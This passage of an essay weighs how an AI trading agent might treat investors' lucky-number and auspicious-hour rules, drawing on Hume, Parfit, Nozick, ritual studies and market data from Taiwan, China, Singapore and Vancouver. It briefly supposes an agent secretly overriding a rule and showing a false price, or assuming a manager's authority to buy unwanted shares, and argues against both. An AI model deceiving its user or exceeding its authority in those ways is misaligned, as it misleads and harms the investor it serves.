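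Regulators' vocabulary doesn't distinguish between these jobs either. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists the kinds of AI agent that FINRA's member firms are exploring, including a "trade execution agent" that analyses market conditions, generates trading strategies and carries out the trades. A human who did all that would be much more than an executing broker. Firms also benefit from the confusion, because they can describe every agent as the kind with the fewest duties.

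Supporters of the role-based view can reply that people can agree on the role in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that those affected negotiate the standards for an AI system when they design it, or for a whole class of systems. Without an agreement, developers could ask what the parties would have agreed to. And when a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each have their own system. One investor's agent can consult an almanac while another's ignores it, without the two investors having to settle who is right.

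An agreement can also give the agent different roles for different tasks. The investor might agree that the agent will execute any order for a named share exactly as given, will explain what the three rules exclude whenever it recommends something, and may choose companies itself within those rules for up to $500 a month. The agent would say which role it was acting in each time. US firms registered as both brokers and advisers already have to tell customers which capacity they are acting in.

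This reply holds only if the agreement is sound. Customers rarely read terms, let alone negotiate them, and a firm that writes "not an adviser" in its terms may still give advice. The SEC holds that an adviser and a client can shape the fiduciary duty by agreement, if the client gives informed consent, but that the client cannot waive it altogether. If the SEC found that an agent was giving investment advice, a disclaimer in the terms would probably not remove the duty.

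No agreement will cover every case. When an agent's role is unclear, it could assume that it has the narrowest authority to act and the fullest duty to inform the investor. If that assumption is wrong, the investor has read an unnecessary message or missed a trade. An agent that wrongly assumes a manager's authority may buy shares the investor never wanted.

The same separation deals with a weakness in borrowing roles from human finance. Execution-only brokers say little partly because talking to each customer would cost more than the commission. An AI agent can check a calendar and write two sentences for almost nothing. If it noticed that an investor in Chicago was using Delhi's times and kept quiet because its role was only to execute orders, it would be copying a limitation that human brokers have and it doesn't.

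The agreement should also cover the investor's own rules. From the answers to the questions in Robinhood's advisory agreement, a manager would learn how much risk the investor can bear, but an investor could answer all of them without mentioning a lucky number. A firm could also ask, as European advisers do about sustainability, whether the investor wants to avoid any shares, prices or times, and would still avoid them if it cost money.

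## Is the preference a mistaken means or something wanted for itself?

Whether an investor would keep a rule that costs money depends largely on why they have it. An investor who trades at auspicious hours to earn more has chosen a means to an end, possibly a bad one, while one who waits for those hours out of devotion wants the waiting itself. People who favour idealized preferences would correct the profit-seeking investor and leave the devout one alone, whereas people who favour carrying out instructions see no need to distinguish between them.

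### What reason can judge

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can tell people what is true and what causes what, but not what to want. He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief, either that something exists or that a means will get people what they want. For example, if Hume longed for a fruit because he thought it was delicious, his longing would stop once someone convinced him that it wasn't.

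An investor who puts an 8 in the order price because they expect it to make the company do better is using a means that doesn't work. (Lucky numbers can be profitable when other buyers believe in them, but then the investor's belief about those buyers is correct.) An investor who simply likes 8s has made no mistake, and on Hume's view the liking isn't irrational, however much money it costs. Hume even held that people can knowingly prefer their own lesser good to a greater one without going against reason.

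An agent that followed Hume would correct a person's mistaken beliefs and leave their ends alone, much as the idealizing theories recommend. But this approach relies on two disputed claims. The first is that no end is irrational in itself. The second is that a desire gives way "without any opposition," as Hume put it, once the person sees the mistake behind it.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, and when Tuesday arrives he will mind it as anyone would. Although the man has no false beliefs, Parfit concluded that his preference is irrational because nothing about a Tuesday makes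 pain matter less.

An investor who observes Rahu Kaal and won't buy between 10:30 and noon on a Friday thinks that something changes at 10:30, even though the share is the same as it was at 10:29. If they are wrong, the mistake is in a belief, which Hume's test already covers. Few people who set such a rule would say that the period has no religious or family meaning, brings no bad luck and feels like any other, and that they would still give up money to avoid it. An investor would have to say all of this to be like Parfit's man.

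The philosopher Sharon Street doubted that even Parfit's man is irrational once someone describes him in detail. She imagined Indy, whose psychology changes every Tuesday so that he feels pain but is detached from it, which makes scheduling a painful operation for a Tuesday seem sensible. Richard Chappell replied, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he hardly suffers then. Chappell would offer him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, while brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

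The same test helps with a dread of the number 4. An investor who would lie awake over a price ending in 4 resembles Indy, because the 4 makes them feel worse and wanting to sleep is an ordinary reason to avoid it. If they would also pay to avoid a 4 on an order they will never see, they want something besides peace of mind, such as loyalty to a family custom. The rule would be as arbitrary as the man's indifference to Tuesdays only if they could say nothing in its favour.

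Parfit may well be right that some ends are irrational, but that does little to help a trading agent decide whether to follow an investor's rule. The agent would have to know that the investor had no reason for the rule, which is much harder than knowing that they gave none. The harm it prevented would also usually be small, such as a loss of three cents a share, rather than agony.

### Acts that stand for something

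People often do something because of what it expresses. A widower who lays flowers on a grave doesn't expect them to cause anything. An act's symbolic value is the worth it has for what it expresses, apart from what it causes.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made room for this in decision theory in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He proposed that a rational person maximizes what Nozick called decision-value, a weighted sum of three kinds of utility:

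DV(A) = W<sub>c</sub> × CEU(A) + W<sub>e</sub> × EEU(A) + W<sub>s</sub> × SU(A)

CEU is the expected utility of what act A would cause. EEU is the expected utility of what A gives the person evidence for, whether or not A causes it. SU is the utility of what A symbolizes. The weights represent how much confidence or importance the person gives to each.

Suppose the order for 100 shares at $20.38 has an even chance of filling. If it fills, the investor saves three cents a share compared with buying now, and if not, they later pay 20 cents a share more. Waiting costs an average of 100 × (0.5 × $0.20 − 0.5 × $0.03), or $8.50. The 8 in the price is not evidence about the company, so the evidential term is zero. Assuming equal weights, the investor should wait if the 8 is worth $15 to them because it honours the grandmother who taught them about money, but buy now if it is worth only $5.

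An obvious objection is that people could justify anything by saying that it symbolizes something. Nozick recognized that symbols can mislead, and suggested that governments may keep up anti-drug measures that don't reduce drug use, because the measures have come to stand for reducing it. The price rule can have the same flaw if the 8 stands for prosperity but following the rule leaves the investor with less money. That isn't a contradiction, but most investors would probably want to know that the rule was reducing their wealth.

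*Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) connects Nozick's idea with a much older part of decision theory. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure people's beliefs from the bets they would accept. His method needed "ethically neutral" propositions, meaning ones whose truth doesn't matter to the person for its own sake. Once the profit is fixed, "the price ends in 8" is neutral for an investor who wants only money, but not for one who values the 8. The similarity suggests that symbolic value is a less exotic addition to decision theory than it looks.

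One act can also stand for a series of acts. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, lectures from 1991, Nozick asked how a rule such as "never eat snacks between meals" helps people resist temptation. One snack does almost no harm, so there is little reason to refuse it. By adopting the rule, a person makes this snack stand for all the later ones, so eating it now carries the harm of all of them. Breaking the rule once makes further lapses more likely, though not certain, partly because the person loses confidence in their ability to keep it.

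The hour rule could work this way for an investor who trades too much. If the agent makes an exception on Friday because a price looks good, the investor has less reason to expect the rule to hold the next time a price looks good. Nozick also recommended rules clear enough that people can't fudge whether they have broken them, and "never trade between 10:30 and noon" is much harder to fudge than "trade less." An arbitrary rule can therefore be a sensible means of self-control, and an agent that judged it by whether auspicious hours earn more would be testing it against the wrong goal.

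### The hour rule as worship and as a way to make money

An investor who avoids buying during Rahu Kaal only to earn more would buy at whatever hour price records showed to be best, but one who waits as an act of worship would not. An agent can't offer the devout investor another way to get the same thing, because the waiting is what they want, just as a pill that produces the same weight loss can't replace a religious fast. The agent could buy during Rahu Kaal and suggest giving the extra profit to a temple, but that would be a different act of devotion from the one the investor chose.

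People seem to treat religious beliefs differently from superstitions. In *Rationality, Irrationality, and Arationality*, Lehmann, Montgomery and colleagues (2017) asked participants to rate the grounds for various beliefs. Participants were more likely to say that religious beliefs don't need evidence than to say the same of beliefs about black cats or extrasensory perception. This conference poster describes people's attitudes but doesn't show that they are justified. Still, it suggests that many devout investors would consider a chart of Friday returns irrelevant.

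Many investors probably have both motives. People who pray for rain usually want the rain as well as the prayer, and an investor may observe Rahu Kaal out of devotion while also hoping that it helps the account. If they learn that it doesn't, devotion is still a reason to observe it. They might still refuse to begin a new investment during Rahu Kaal but let the agent sell a collapsing share. An agent that classified the whole rule as either a means or an end would miss that compromise.

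### Following a rule without believing it

Other investors know that a 4 is harmless and have no religious or family reason to avoid it, but they avoid it anyway. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, the psychologist Jane Risen (2016) offered an explanation. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast system that produces intuitions and a slow one that can correct them. On the usual account, people who notice a mistaken intuition correct it. Risen argued that noticing and correcting are separate steps, so people can see that an intuition is wrong and still go along with it, which she called acquiescence. A newspaper article about the work, *Believing What You Don't Believe* (Risen and Nussbaum, 2015), makes the same point about superstitious beliefs that people recognize as impossible.

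Even with money at stake, people sometimes choose odds they know are worse. In 1994 Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a dollar each time they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. They could draw from a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a large one with, for example, 7 in 100. Many chose the large bowl, saying they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The MIT Press Reader's *The Powerful Role of Magical Beliefs in Our Everyday Thinking* describes a similar pattern in students, who often use rituals while denying that the rituals cause anything.

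Hume was therefore too optimistic about how easily people give up their desires. A warning that the last digit doesn't affect the company also wouldn't help an investor who already knows this and wants the 8 anyway, though they may still not know how much the rule costs.

It is harder to say which preference is really theirs, because their considered opinion is that they should buy at $20.41, but their instruction is to wait. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered one way to decide in 1971, when he pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. Similarly, an investor who is amused by their habit of avoiding 4s and content to keep it accepts the preference as their own, unlike one who is ashamed of it and hoped an agent would help them stop. But the ashamed investor would have little reason to type the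 rule into the agent's instructions.

Unlike someone choosing between two bowls of jelly beans, the investor can also write the rule in advance, at leisure and with no unlucky price in front of them, so keeping it is some evidence that they accept it. But an agent makes acquiescence almost effortless. An investor who had to cancel and retype dozens of orders a year would probably get tired of avoiding 4s. With an agent, they type the rule once and may go on paying for it long after they would have stopped avoiding 4s by hand. A regular report of the cost gives them a chance to reconsider.

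### Do charms and rituals help?

A rule that brings no luck could still be useful if following it makes people calmer or more confident. In 2010 Lysann Damisch, Barbara Stoberock and Thomas Mussweiler, psychologists in Cologne, reported four experiments in which students did better when they had a lucky object or were wished luck. In a putting task, the experimenter told some students that their golf ball had turned out to be lucky. In a dexterity task, some heard the German equivalent of "I'll keep my fingers crossed." In the other two tasks, students handed over lucky charms they had brought from home, and only some got them back before starting.

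| Task | Students | With luck | Without | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten golf putts | 28 | 6.4 holed | 4.8 holed | 0.83 |
| Tilting 36 small balls into holes | 51 | 192 seconds | 320 and 342 seconds (two control groups) | 0.72 and 0.98 |
| Memory game (combined score, lower is better) | 41 | −0.27 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Making words from eight letters | 29 | 46 words | 31 words | 0.77 |

Students with their charms felt more confident, and they kept working on the word task for about twelve minutes, compared with seven for students without them. They were not measurably less anxious in the memory game, so the charms seemed to help by raising confidence.

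The groups were small, however, and later work casts doubt on the effect. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014), in *Replication of the Superstition and Performance Study*, repeated the golf experiment with 124 American students. Those with the "lucky" ball felt luckier, but they putted only 2 percent better, which could easily be chance. In a second attempt with 111 students, the lucky balls had green clovers and the experimenter sounded more excited, but the difference was only 2.5 percent. Together the two experiments gave a *d* of 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

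Calin-Jageman and Caldwell then combined their results with nine earlier ones and got an average *d* of 0.40. That average is hard to interpret, because some studies found a large effect and others almost none, and the four with the strongest designs found no benefit. Luck might help only people who lack confidence or motivation, but nobody has established that. A 2025 replication also failed to support the related claim that raising people's expectations improves their putting, according to *Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

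*Don't stop believing* (Brooks, Schroeder and colleagues, 2016) tested whether rituals affect anxiety. In one experiment, 85 students had to sing a pop song in front of an experimenter. Some first drew a picture of their feelings, sprinkled salt on it, counted to five, crumpled it up and threw it away, while the others sat quietly for a minute. The paper reported that the ritual lowered anxiety from 5.9 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 1.29) and raised singing accuracy from 66 to 78 percent.

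These figures are unreliable. The journal retracted the paper on 1 October 2024, as *The Business School Scandal That Just Keeps Getting Bigger* (Engber, 2024) reported. In the spreadsheet for a follow-up experiment with 167 students, the last heart-rate readings rose steadily across more than 100 consecutive students, which real readings would not do. The paper's authors had requested the retraction. Their audit, summarized on the website Many Co-Authors, found unexplained problems in the data from both singing experiments, and they could not find the raw data for either. A 2018 paper on rituals and dieting by some of the same researchers was also retracted. The ritual's apparent benefit disappeared when one of them corrected the group labels of 15 participants.

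Other evidence suggests that rituals calm people a little. *Effects of predictable behavioral patterns on anxiety dynamics* reports a preregistered experiment in which researchers made participants anxious, then assigned them a ritualized activity, an ordinary activity or nothing. Anxiety fell only slightly more in the ritual group. Rituals that people already practise may work better. Catholic students who recited the Rosary became less anxious than students who watched a religious film, according to the magazine Nautilus. In an experiment in Mauritius, researchers made 75 women nervous about public speaking. Those who then performed their usual temple ritual reported less anxiety than those who sat and rested.

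The strongest results are for athletes' routines before a shot or serve. *The effectiveness of pre-performance routines in sports* (2024), a meta-analysis, found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations in controlled experiments without pressure, and 0.70 under pressure. But many such routines, such as breathing exercises or picturing the shot, help athletes concentrate, so these results are poor evidence that wearing lucky socks improves performance.

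### When the agent keeps the rule

In nearly all these experiments, the person who had the charm or performed the ritual then did the task. When an investor uses an agent, the agent makes the trade. Confidence might steady a golfer's hands, but an agent doesn't get nervous, and a share price doesn't depend on how the buyer feels. So the performance benefit, if there is one, doesn't carry over to the trade.

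Confidence could even do harm. Peter Darke and Jonathan Freedman found in 1997 that after a lucky event, people who believed in luck became more confident and bet more on an unrelated task. An investor who feels lucky because every order ends in 8 might invest more than they can afford to lose.

Having an agent follow the preference could still calm the investor, who has to live with the account. Someone who trusts that the agent is avoiding 4s may sleep better and be less likely to sell in a panic. A little evidence suggests that people can benefit from a ritual that others perform. *Dance for the dead*, a field study of a festival, found that watching was associated with lower anxiety, while taking part was not. The researchers didn't assign people to watch or take part, and anxiety was low to begin with, so this is only a hint. The watchers also saw the ritual in person, whereas an investor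 may see only a line on a statement.

Even if the rule's only value were to keep the investor calm, secretly overriding it and showing a false price on the statement would work only until the investor found out. With an anxious investor's agreement, an agent can instead leave the last digit off the summary screen and keep the full price one click away.

Symbolic value is more likely to remain when someone else carries out the act. A person who orders a wreath from a florist still honours the dead, and a Hindu family can sponsor a temple ritual that a priest performs in their name. An investor can likewise express respect by setting the rule and accepting its cost, without typing the 8 themselves. Some practices, such as fasting, can't be delegated. A devout investor may have views on whether an agent can observe an auspicious hour for them, or whether they need to give the final approval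 themselves.

### Three questions for the investor

An agent could learn a good deal about a rule by asking three questions when the investor sets it.

The agent can ask, "Would you still want this if these trades earned no more than others?" An investor who wants the 8 only for profit will say no, and the agent can then explain that the digit doesn't affect the company. One who wants it for their grandmother will say yes. The question should mention earnings rather than "the result", because an overtrader cares about trading less and a devout investor may be hoping for blessings outside the account.

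The agent can ask what the investor would pay to keep the rule. If the answer is $5 an order, and the investor agrees to let the agent use the figure this way, the agent can follow the rule when it costs less than that and drop it when it costs more. People's valuations are unreliable, as the experiment with coffee mugs showed, so the agent might also ask how much the investor would need to gain before giving the rule up. Some devout investors will refuse to name a price. The agent shouldn't record a refusal as zero, since it more likely means that they wouldn't give up the rule for any amount.

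Asking the user "Would you want it done if you never knew?" separates a wish for peace of mind from other reasons for the preference. An investor who dreads 4s may not care about one they never see, while someone who observes an auspicious hour as an act of worship will care whether the agent really waited. An answer of no doesn't give the agent permission to lie, because the investor has said only that an unseen 4 wouldn't bother them, not that they want to be lied to.

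An investor may say that they would drop the rule if it made no difference, would pay nothing for it, and wouldn't care if they never knew. But when the agent offers to remove the rule, the investor says to leave it in. Risen's work suggests that such people are fairly common. The agent could point out once that the answers conflict, but that last reply would still be its best evidence of what the investor wants.

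## What lucky numbers cost investors and home buyers

An investor can't judge whether following a rule is worth the cost without knowing the cost. Economists can estimate it for lucky numbers because exchanges and property registers record the price and the code or address of every sale. People who favour 8s tend to end up with less money, but it is much less clear how much of the difference comes from the 8s.

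### Orders ending in 8

Some individual traders in Taiwan have a habit much like the price rule. *Do Superstitious Traders Lose Money?* (Bhattacharya, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) examined about 108 million limit orders placed on the Taiwan Futures Exchange between January 2003 and September 2008. The orders were for index futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the Taiwanese stock market. Prices ranged from 4,011 to 9,934 points over those years but moved within only about 87 points on an average day, so a trader picking a price was mostly picking its last two digits.

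Individuals ended 9.8 percent of their orders in 8 and 6.3 percent in 4, compared with an average of 7.4 percent for each of the digits 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9. These figures are all below the 10 percent expected if traders had no favourite digits, because individuals placed almost 40 percent of their orders at round prices ending in 0 or 5. Institutions used 8 and 4 almost equally. The shares were 10.3 and 10.0 percent for Taiwanese institutions, and 9.7 and 9.4 percent for foreign ones.

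Bhattacharya and colleagues then gave each trader a yearly score equal to the share of their orders ending in 8 minus the share ending in 4. A trader with twelve 8s and five 4s in 100 orders scores 0.07. The researchers sorted individual traders into five equal groups by one year's score and compared the groups' performance the next year. A basis point is one hundredth of one percent.

| | Least superstitious fifth | Most superstitious fifth | Gap |
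|---|---|---|---|
| Limit orders, return by that day's close | −7.8 basis points | −9.5 basis points | 1.7 |
| Limit orders, return after five more days | −17.9 basis points | −24.2 basis points | 6.3 |
| Market orders, return by that day's close | −3.9 basis points | −5.2 basis points | 1.3 |
| Completed trades in a year | 61 | 43 | 18 |
| Total loss in a year | about US$4,200 | about US$7,400 | about US$3,200 |

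Every group lost money, including the one that favored 8s least. The gap of $3,200 a year is large because futures let people trade contracts worth far more than they deposit. At 7,000 points, one full-size contract was worth about $45,000, so a small percentage difference came to a large sum. The evidence for the yearly figure is weaker than for the 1.7 basis points, because the yearly figure depends on a difference in daily profits that would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

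The score is rough. The study included anyone who placed at least ten limit orders in each of two consecutive years. Someone with ten orders, one ending in 8 and none in 4, would score 0.1, enough to be placed in the most superstitious fifth. That group therefore contained many people with no particular feeling about the number 8. The least superstitious fifth consisted of people who had used 4 at least as often as 8, some of them surely by accident. Such errors usually make a real difference between groups look smaller, so they don't explain the gap.

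### Did the 8s cause the losses?

Most of the evidence suggests that people who favour 8s lose money because they are weaker traders, rather than because of the 8s themselves.

The most superstitious traders also did worse on market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. Traders don't choose the price of a market order, so they can't choose a lucky one. Yet the gap was 1.3 basis points, not much smaller than on limit orders.

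In an appendix, Bhattacharya and colleagues separated the limit orders by last digit. The most superstitious fifth of investors did worse than the least superstitious at all ten digits, whereas a cost of choosing 8 should have shown up mainly in orders ending in 8. The gap was 1.7 basis points for prices ending in 8, 2.0 for those ending in 0, and 2.1 for digits other than 0, 4 and 8. Orders ending in 8 were among the most superstitious group's better ones, losing 7.3 basis points by the end of the day, compared with 9.7 for digits other than 0, 4 and 8.

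Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that a superstition could lead to poorly chosen prices at every digit. Someone who avoids 4 has to place those orders at other digits, perhaps 3 or 5, so some prices there are poorly chosen too. That is possible, but it can't explain the losses on market orders.

Traders with high scores also tended to place smaller orders, which suggests they had less money, and to hold losing positions for longer. When Bhattacharya and colleagues adjusted for these differences, along with experience, past returns and a fondness for round numbers, most of the gap disappeared. A trader whose score was one standard deviation higher then did only 0.24 basis points worse within the day, or 24 cents on a $10,000 trade. With the same adjustments, the within-day estimate for market orders was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the comparison with market orders is only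 suggestive.

The study also included two placebo tests. In one, Bhattacharya and colleagues replaced the score with the share of orders ending in 7 minus the share ending in 3, two digits with no special meaning in Chinese culture. The new score did not predict returns, which suggests that favoring 8 over 4 is linked to returns in a way that other uneven habits are not. In the other test, they looked for the same pattern among institutions and found none. That result is less persuasive because they had only 563 yearly records for Taiwanese institutions, compared with more than 140,000 for individuals, and could easily have missed a small effect.

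Bhattacharya and colleagues blame the losses on bad timing. On the market's worst days, purchases made up 72 percent of the contracts traded by the most superstitious fifth of investors, compared with 63 percent for the least superstitious fifth. On the best days the two groups hardly differed. The likely reason is that the superstitious traders left their orders unattended. Suppose a trader bids 6,988 when the market is at 7,010 and doesn't check the order again. Bad news then pushes the market down to 6,950. Faster traders sell to him at 6,988, leaving him with a 38-point loss. More superstitious traders left their orders waiting longer, whatever the last digit of the price, and institutions made more money trading against them than against less superstitious ones.

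An AI agent could prevent much of this loss while still bidding at prices that end in 8. It could watch the order all day and, when the news arrives, cancel it or lower the bid from 6,988 to 6,938. If the agent instead overrode the investor's preference, bid 6,990 and then ignored the order, the investor would end up two points worse off than with an ignored bid at 6,988.

Traders also relied on lucky digits a little less after a year in which they placed many orders. Their profits on orders ending in 8 had no clear effect on this change, so they seem to have learned from practice rather than from those results. An investor whose agent places every order wouldn't get that practice.

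### Working out the price rule

The cost of favoring prices that end in 8 is hard to isolate in trading records, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of its size. A trader who moves each price to the nearest one ending in 8 shifts it by zero to five points, or 2.5 points on average if all ten final digits are equally likely. At an index level of 7,000, that is about 3.6 basis points, or roughly $16 on a full-size Taiwanese contract.

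This is how far the order moves, not what the trader loses. If a bid moves down from 7,001 to 6,998, it is less likely to fill, but the trader pays three points less if it does. If a bid moves up from 7,005 to 7,008, the trader may pay three points more but is more likely to get the contract. Over many orders, the moves up and down roughly cancel. The trader is worse off only if the original price balanced cost against the chance of a trade better than the new one does. An individual who would otherwise have bid a round number probably hadn't calculated that balance very precisely.

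A buyer who refuses to pay more than the original price can only adjust it down, by an average of 4.5 points, or 6.4 basis points. That buyer will miss more trades, which can cost much more than a few points if the market then rises.

The same arithmetic gives another reason to doubt that the 8s caused the losses in Taiwan. If a superstitious trader moved one order in five by the average 2.5 points, and lost the full amount each time, the trader would lose about 0.7 basis points per order. That is less than half of the 1.7 basis points that separated the top and bottom groups. The true figure is probably much lower, since many of the moves would have been harmless or even helpful.

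For shares, a move of 2.5 cents matters more when the price is low. It is about 12 basis points on a share at $20.41, but only a little over one basis point at $200. If an investor puts the whole $10,000 into shares at around $20, the move changes the total bill by about $12, up or down. At $2 a share the change would be $125, and an agent might reasonably mention the rule again before placing that order.

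Other people's superstitions can also delay an investor's trades. *Superstition Everywhere* (Zhang and Du, 2022) covers prices in China's stock, bond and currency markets up to 2021. Zhang and Du left out prices ending in 0, so each remaining digit would appear 11.1 percent of the time if all were equally common. Among stock opening prices set by auction, 13.6 percent ended in 8 and 8.6 percent ended in 4. Exchanges generally fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, so a bid ending in 8 probably has more bids ahead of it than one ending in 7 or 9. An investor who follows the price rule in Shanghai may therefore wait longer than one who follows it in New York.

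A lucky digit can have a more definite cost when it is part of what the investor buys. Typing an 8 into a limit order carries no extra charge, but a bond issuer can charge for an 8 if enough buyers want one. Zhang and Du found that among bonds Chinese non-financial companies sold to the public on an exchange, those with an interest rate ending in 8 paid 5.36 basis points less than others, relative to a benchmark. On $10,000 of bonds, the buyer gives up $5.36 a year. They found no such difference in the market where banks trade with one another.

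### Lucky codes in Shanghai and Shenzhen

Superstition about the numbers in listing codes affects which companies' shares people own, and in China it seems to have affected share prices. In *Superstition and Financial Decision Making*, Hirshleifer, Jian and Zhang (2018) studied companies that joined the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges between 1990 and 2013. They considered only the last four digits of each code, because the first two didn't vary within either exchange. They called a code lucky if those four digits included a 6, 8 or 9 and no 4, and unlucky if they included a 4 and no 6, 8 or 9.

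If exchanges assigned those four digits at random, 52.7 percent of codes would be lucky (0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴) and 11.1 percent unlucky (0.7⁴ − 0.6⁴). The rest would contain both kinds of digit or neither. In Shenzhen, 65.4 percent were lucky, 24 percent more than expected, and 8.1 percent were unlucky, 27 percent fewer than expected. In Shanghai, lucky codes were 10 percent more common than expected and unlucky codes were 49 percent less common. These figures exclude the years when Shenzhen assigned codes in sequence. Hirshleifer and colleagues found no formal rule for assigning codes, so companies could have lobbied for lucky ones. Their managers may have been superstitious themselves, or may only have expected investors to be.

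Investors seem to have overpaid for the lucky codes. On the first day of trading, shares with lucky codes rose by about 34 percentage points more than shares with unlucky ones. Over the next three years, the lucky shares returned 0.9 percentage points a month less, or about 10.8 a year, which almost exactly offset their extra first-day gain. Anyone who received them at the original offer price and sold them that day profited from other people's belief in luck, at the buyers' expense. Sceptics could do little to bring the price down, because China largely prohibited short selling (betting that a share will fall).

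The estimate of 10.8 percent a year adjusts for each company's size, its industry, and how its market value compared with its accounting value. When Hirshleifer and colleagues also adjusted for ownership and for signs that a company had made its accounts look better, in a smaller sample, the gap shrank to 0.3 percentage points a month, or 0.5 with a different standard method. The first-day jump is also uncertain, because a difference that size could arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

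Companies with lucky codes may also be unusual in other ways. For example, they were larger and more often state-owned. To account for this, Hirshleifer and colleagues used the income of each company's home province, reasoning that people in poorer provinces are more superstitious and that local income shouldn't otherwise affect later returns. They estimated the effect of a lucky code at 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points a month. That seems too large for a few digits to cause, which suggests that companies from poorer provinces differed in some other way that affected their returns.

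Zhang and Du's work on offer prices, the prices at which companies first sell their shares, gives some independent support. From 1995 to mid-2014, a third of the offer prices they examined ended in 8 and fewer than 5 percent in 4. The excess of 8s disappeared as soon as regulators took control of offer prices in July 2014. Companies with lucky offer prices went on to do about 15 percent worse than other newly listed companies over three years. That is about 5 percent a year, which is closer to the lower estimates for lucky codes than to 10.8 percent.

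### What the code rule would have cost

The investor's code rule forbids 4s but doesn't require 8s, so it would have cost much less than 10.8 percent a year. Suppose an investor spread $10,000 evenly over recently listed companies with lucky and unlucky codes. Across both exchanges, 60.5 percent of the companies had lucky codes and 6.5 percent had unlucky ones, so unlucky companies made up 9.8 percent of the two groups combined. To follow the rule, the investor would move that 9.8 percent of the money into lucky companies, which would cost 9.8 percent of the gap in returns between the two groups.

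| Estimate of the return gap | Per month | Per year | Cost of the code rule on $10,000, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.9 points | 10.8 points | $105 |
| Alternative standard method | 0.5 points | 6.0 points | $59 |
| Allowing for ownership and accounting | 0.3 points | 3.6 points | $35 |

This leaves out the third of companies with mixed or neutral codes. The code rule would also exclude any of these companies whose code contains a 4, such as one ending in 48, but Hirshleifer and colleagues didn't estimate their returns separately. If investors overpaid less for them than for companies with lucky codes, the rule would have cost more than the table suggests.

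The calculation also applies only to companies in their first three years on the market. The overpricing had mostly gone by the end of that period, so an investor choosing among long-established companies would have lost little or nothing from it. An agent could therefore keep the code rule and avoid most of its cost by not buying shares in a company until it has been listed for three years. As with the unattended orders, the investor can keep the lucky number and change the behaviour that makes it expensive.

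The rule may also make an investor's portfolio riskier, because it leaves fewer companies to choose from. The digits in a company's code have little to do with its business, so removing a quarter of a large market more or less at random still leaves plenty of variety. The risk is greater if the rule happens to exclude one or two companies that dominate an industry.

### A premium that lasted longer

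In Taiwan, investors paid extra for lucky codes for longer. Weng and Huang's *Lucky Number Premium* used the same definitions of lucky and unlucky for companies listed there between 1990 and 2015. It compared valuations rather than returns, using Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its assets. Over the first seven years after listing, this ratio averaged 1.07 for companies with lucky codes and 0.98 for those with unlucky ones, a difference of about 9 percent.

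The gap was clear until the 44th month after listing, compared with about three years on the mainland. It faded over the next year and a half, then reappeared in years six to nine. A second measure of valuation did not show the later gap, so the reappearance is doubtful. The rest of the result has one advantage over the mainland evidence, because Taiwanese managers can't choose their company's code. Weng and Huang explain that this prevents ambitious or well-connected companies from picking the lucky ones.

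Weng and Huang found the premium in the 1990s and up to 2008, but not from 2009 to 2015. It appeared only in companies where institutions held less than 40 percent of the shares.

An investor who pays extra for a share with a lucky code loses less if the premium lasts until they sell. Suppose a share would be worth $100 with an ordinary code and sells for $109 with a lucky one. If the premium is still $9 when the investor sells, they get that money back. While they hold the share, a $4 dividend yields 3.7 percent instead of 4, which is a small price for a code they like. But an investor who bought in 2007 and sold in 2012 may have lost the whole $9. An agent could tell the investor about that risk, but it couldn't predict when other people will stop caring about the number.

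### House numbers

The effect of a lucky number on price is easier to isolate in home sales, especially in Singapore, where many high-rises number their units in much the same way. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business described an early version of a study that found units ending in 4 sold for 1.1 percent less and units ending in 8 for 0.8 percent more. The researchers also tested whether the numbers brought luck, and found that residents of both kinds of unit had car accidents at about the same rate.

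A later version put the discount at 1.3 percent for very unlucky addresses and the premium at 1.9 percent for very lucky ones, according to NUS's *Superstition, Conspicuous Spending, and the Housing Market* (2022). On a $1 million home, that is $13,000 less or $19,000 more. Some buyers seemed to want a lucky address partly to show off. Haoming Liu and co-authors reported in a working paper for the same project that the preference was weaker among senior public-sector employees and people buying in luxury districts, who may already have enough status without a lucky address. It was also weaker among people with Western names.

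The effect was larger in Vancouver, a city with many Chinese immigrants. Fortin, Hill and Huang examined nearly 117,000 house sales there for *Superstition in the Housing Market* (2013). Houses with numbers ending in 4 sold for 2.2 percent less than others, and those ending in 8 sold for 2.5 percent more. The differences appeared in neighbourhoods with an above-average share of Chinese residents, which suggests that buyers there cared about the numbers. They also appeared among houses that sold more than once, which Fortin and colleagues saw as consistent with speculation.

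Matthew Shum, Wei Sun and Guangliang Ye found in 2014 that second-hand flats in Chengdu, in western China, sold for more on floors ending in 8 than on other floors. Developers charged the same for new flats whatever the floor number, but those on floors ending in 8 sold about a week sooner. Buyers with more 8s in their phone numbers were more likely to choose these floors, so at least some buyers probably liked the number for its own sake.

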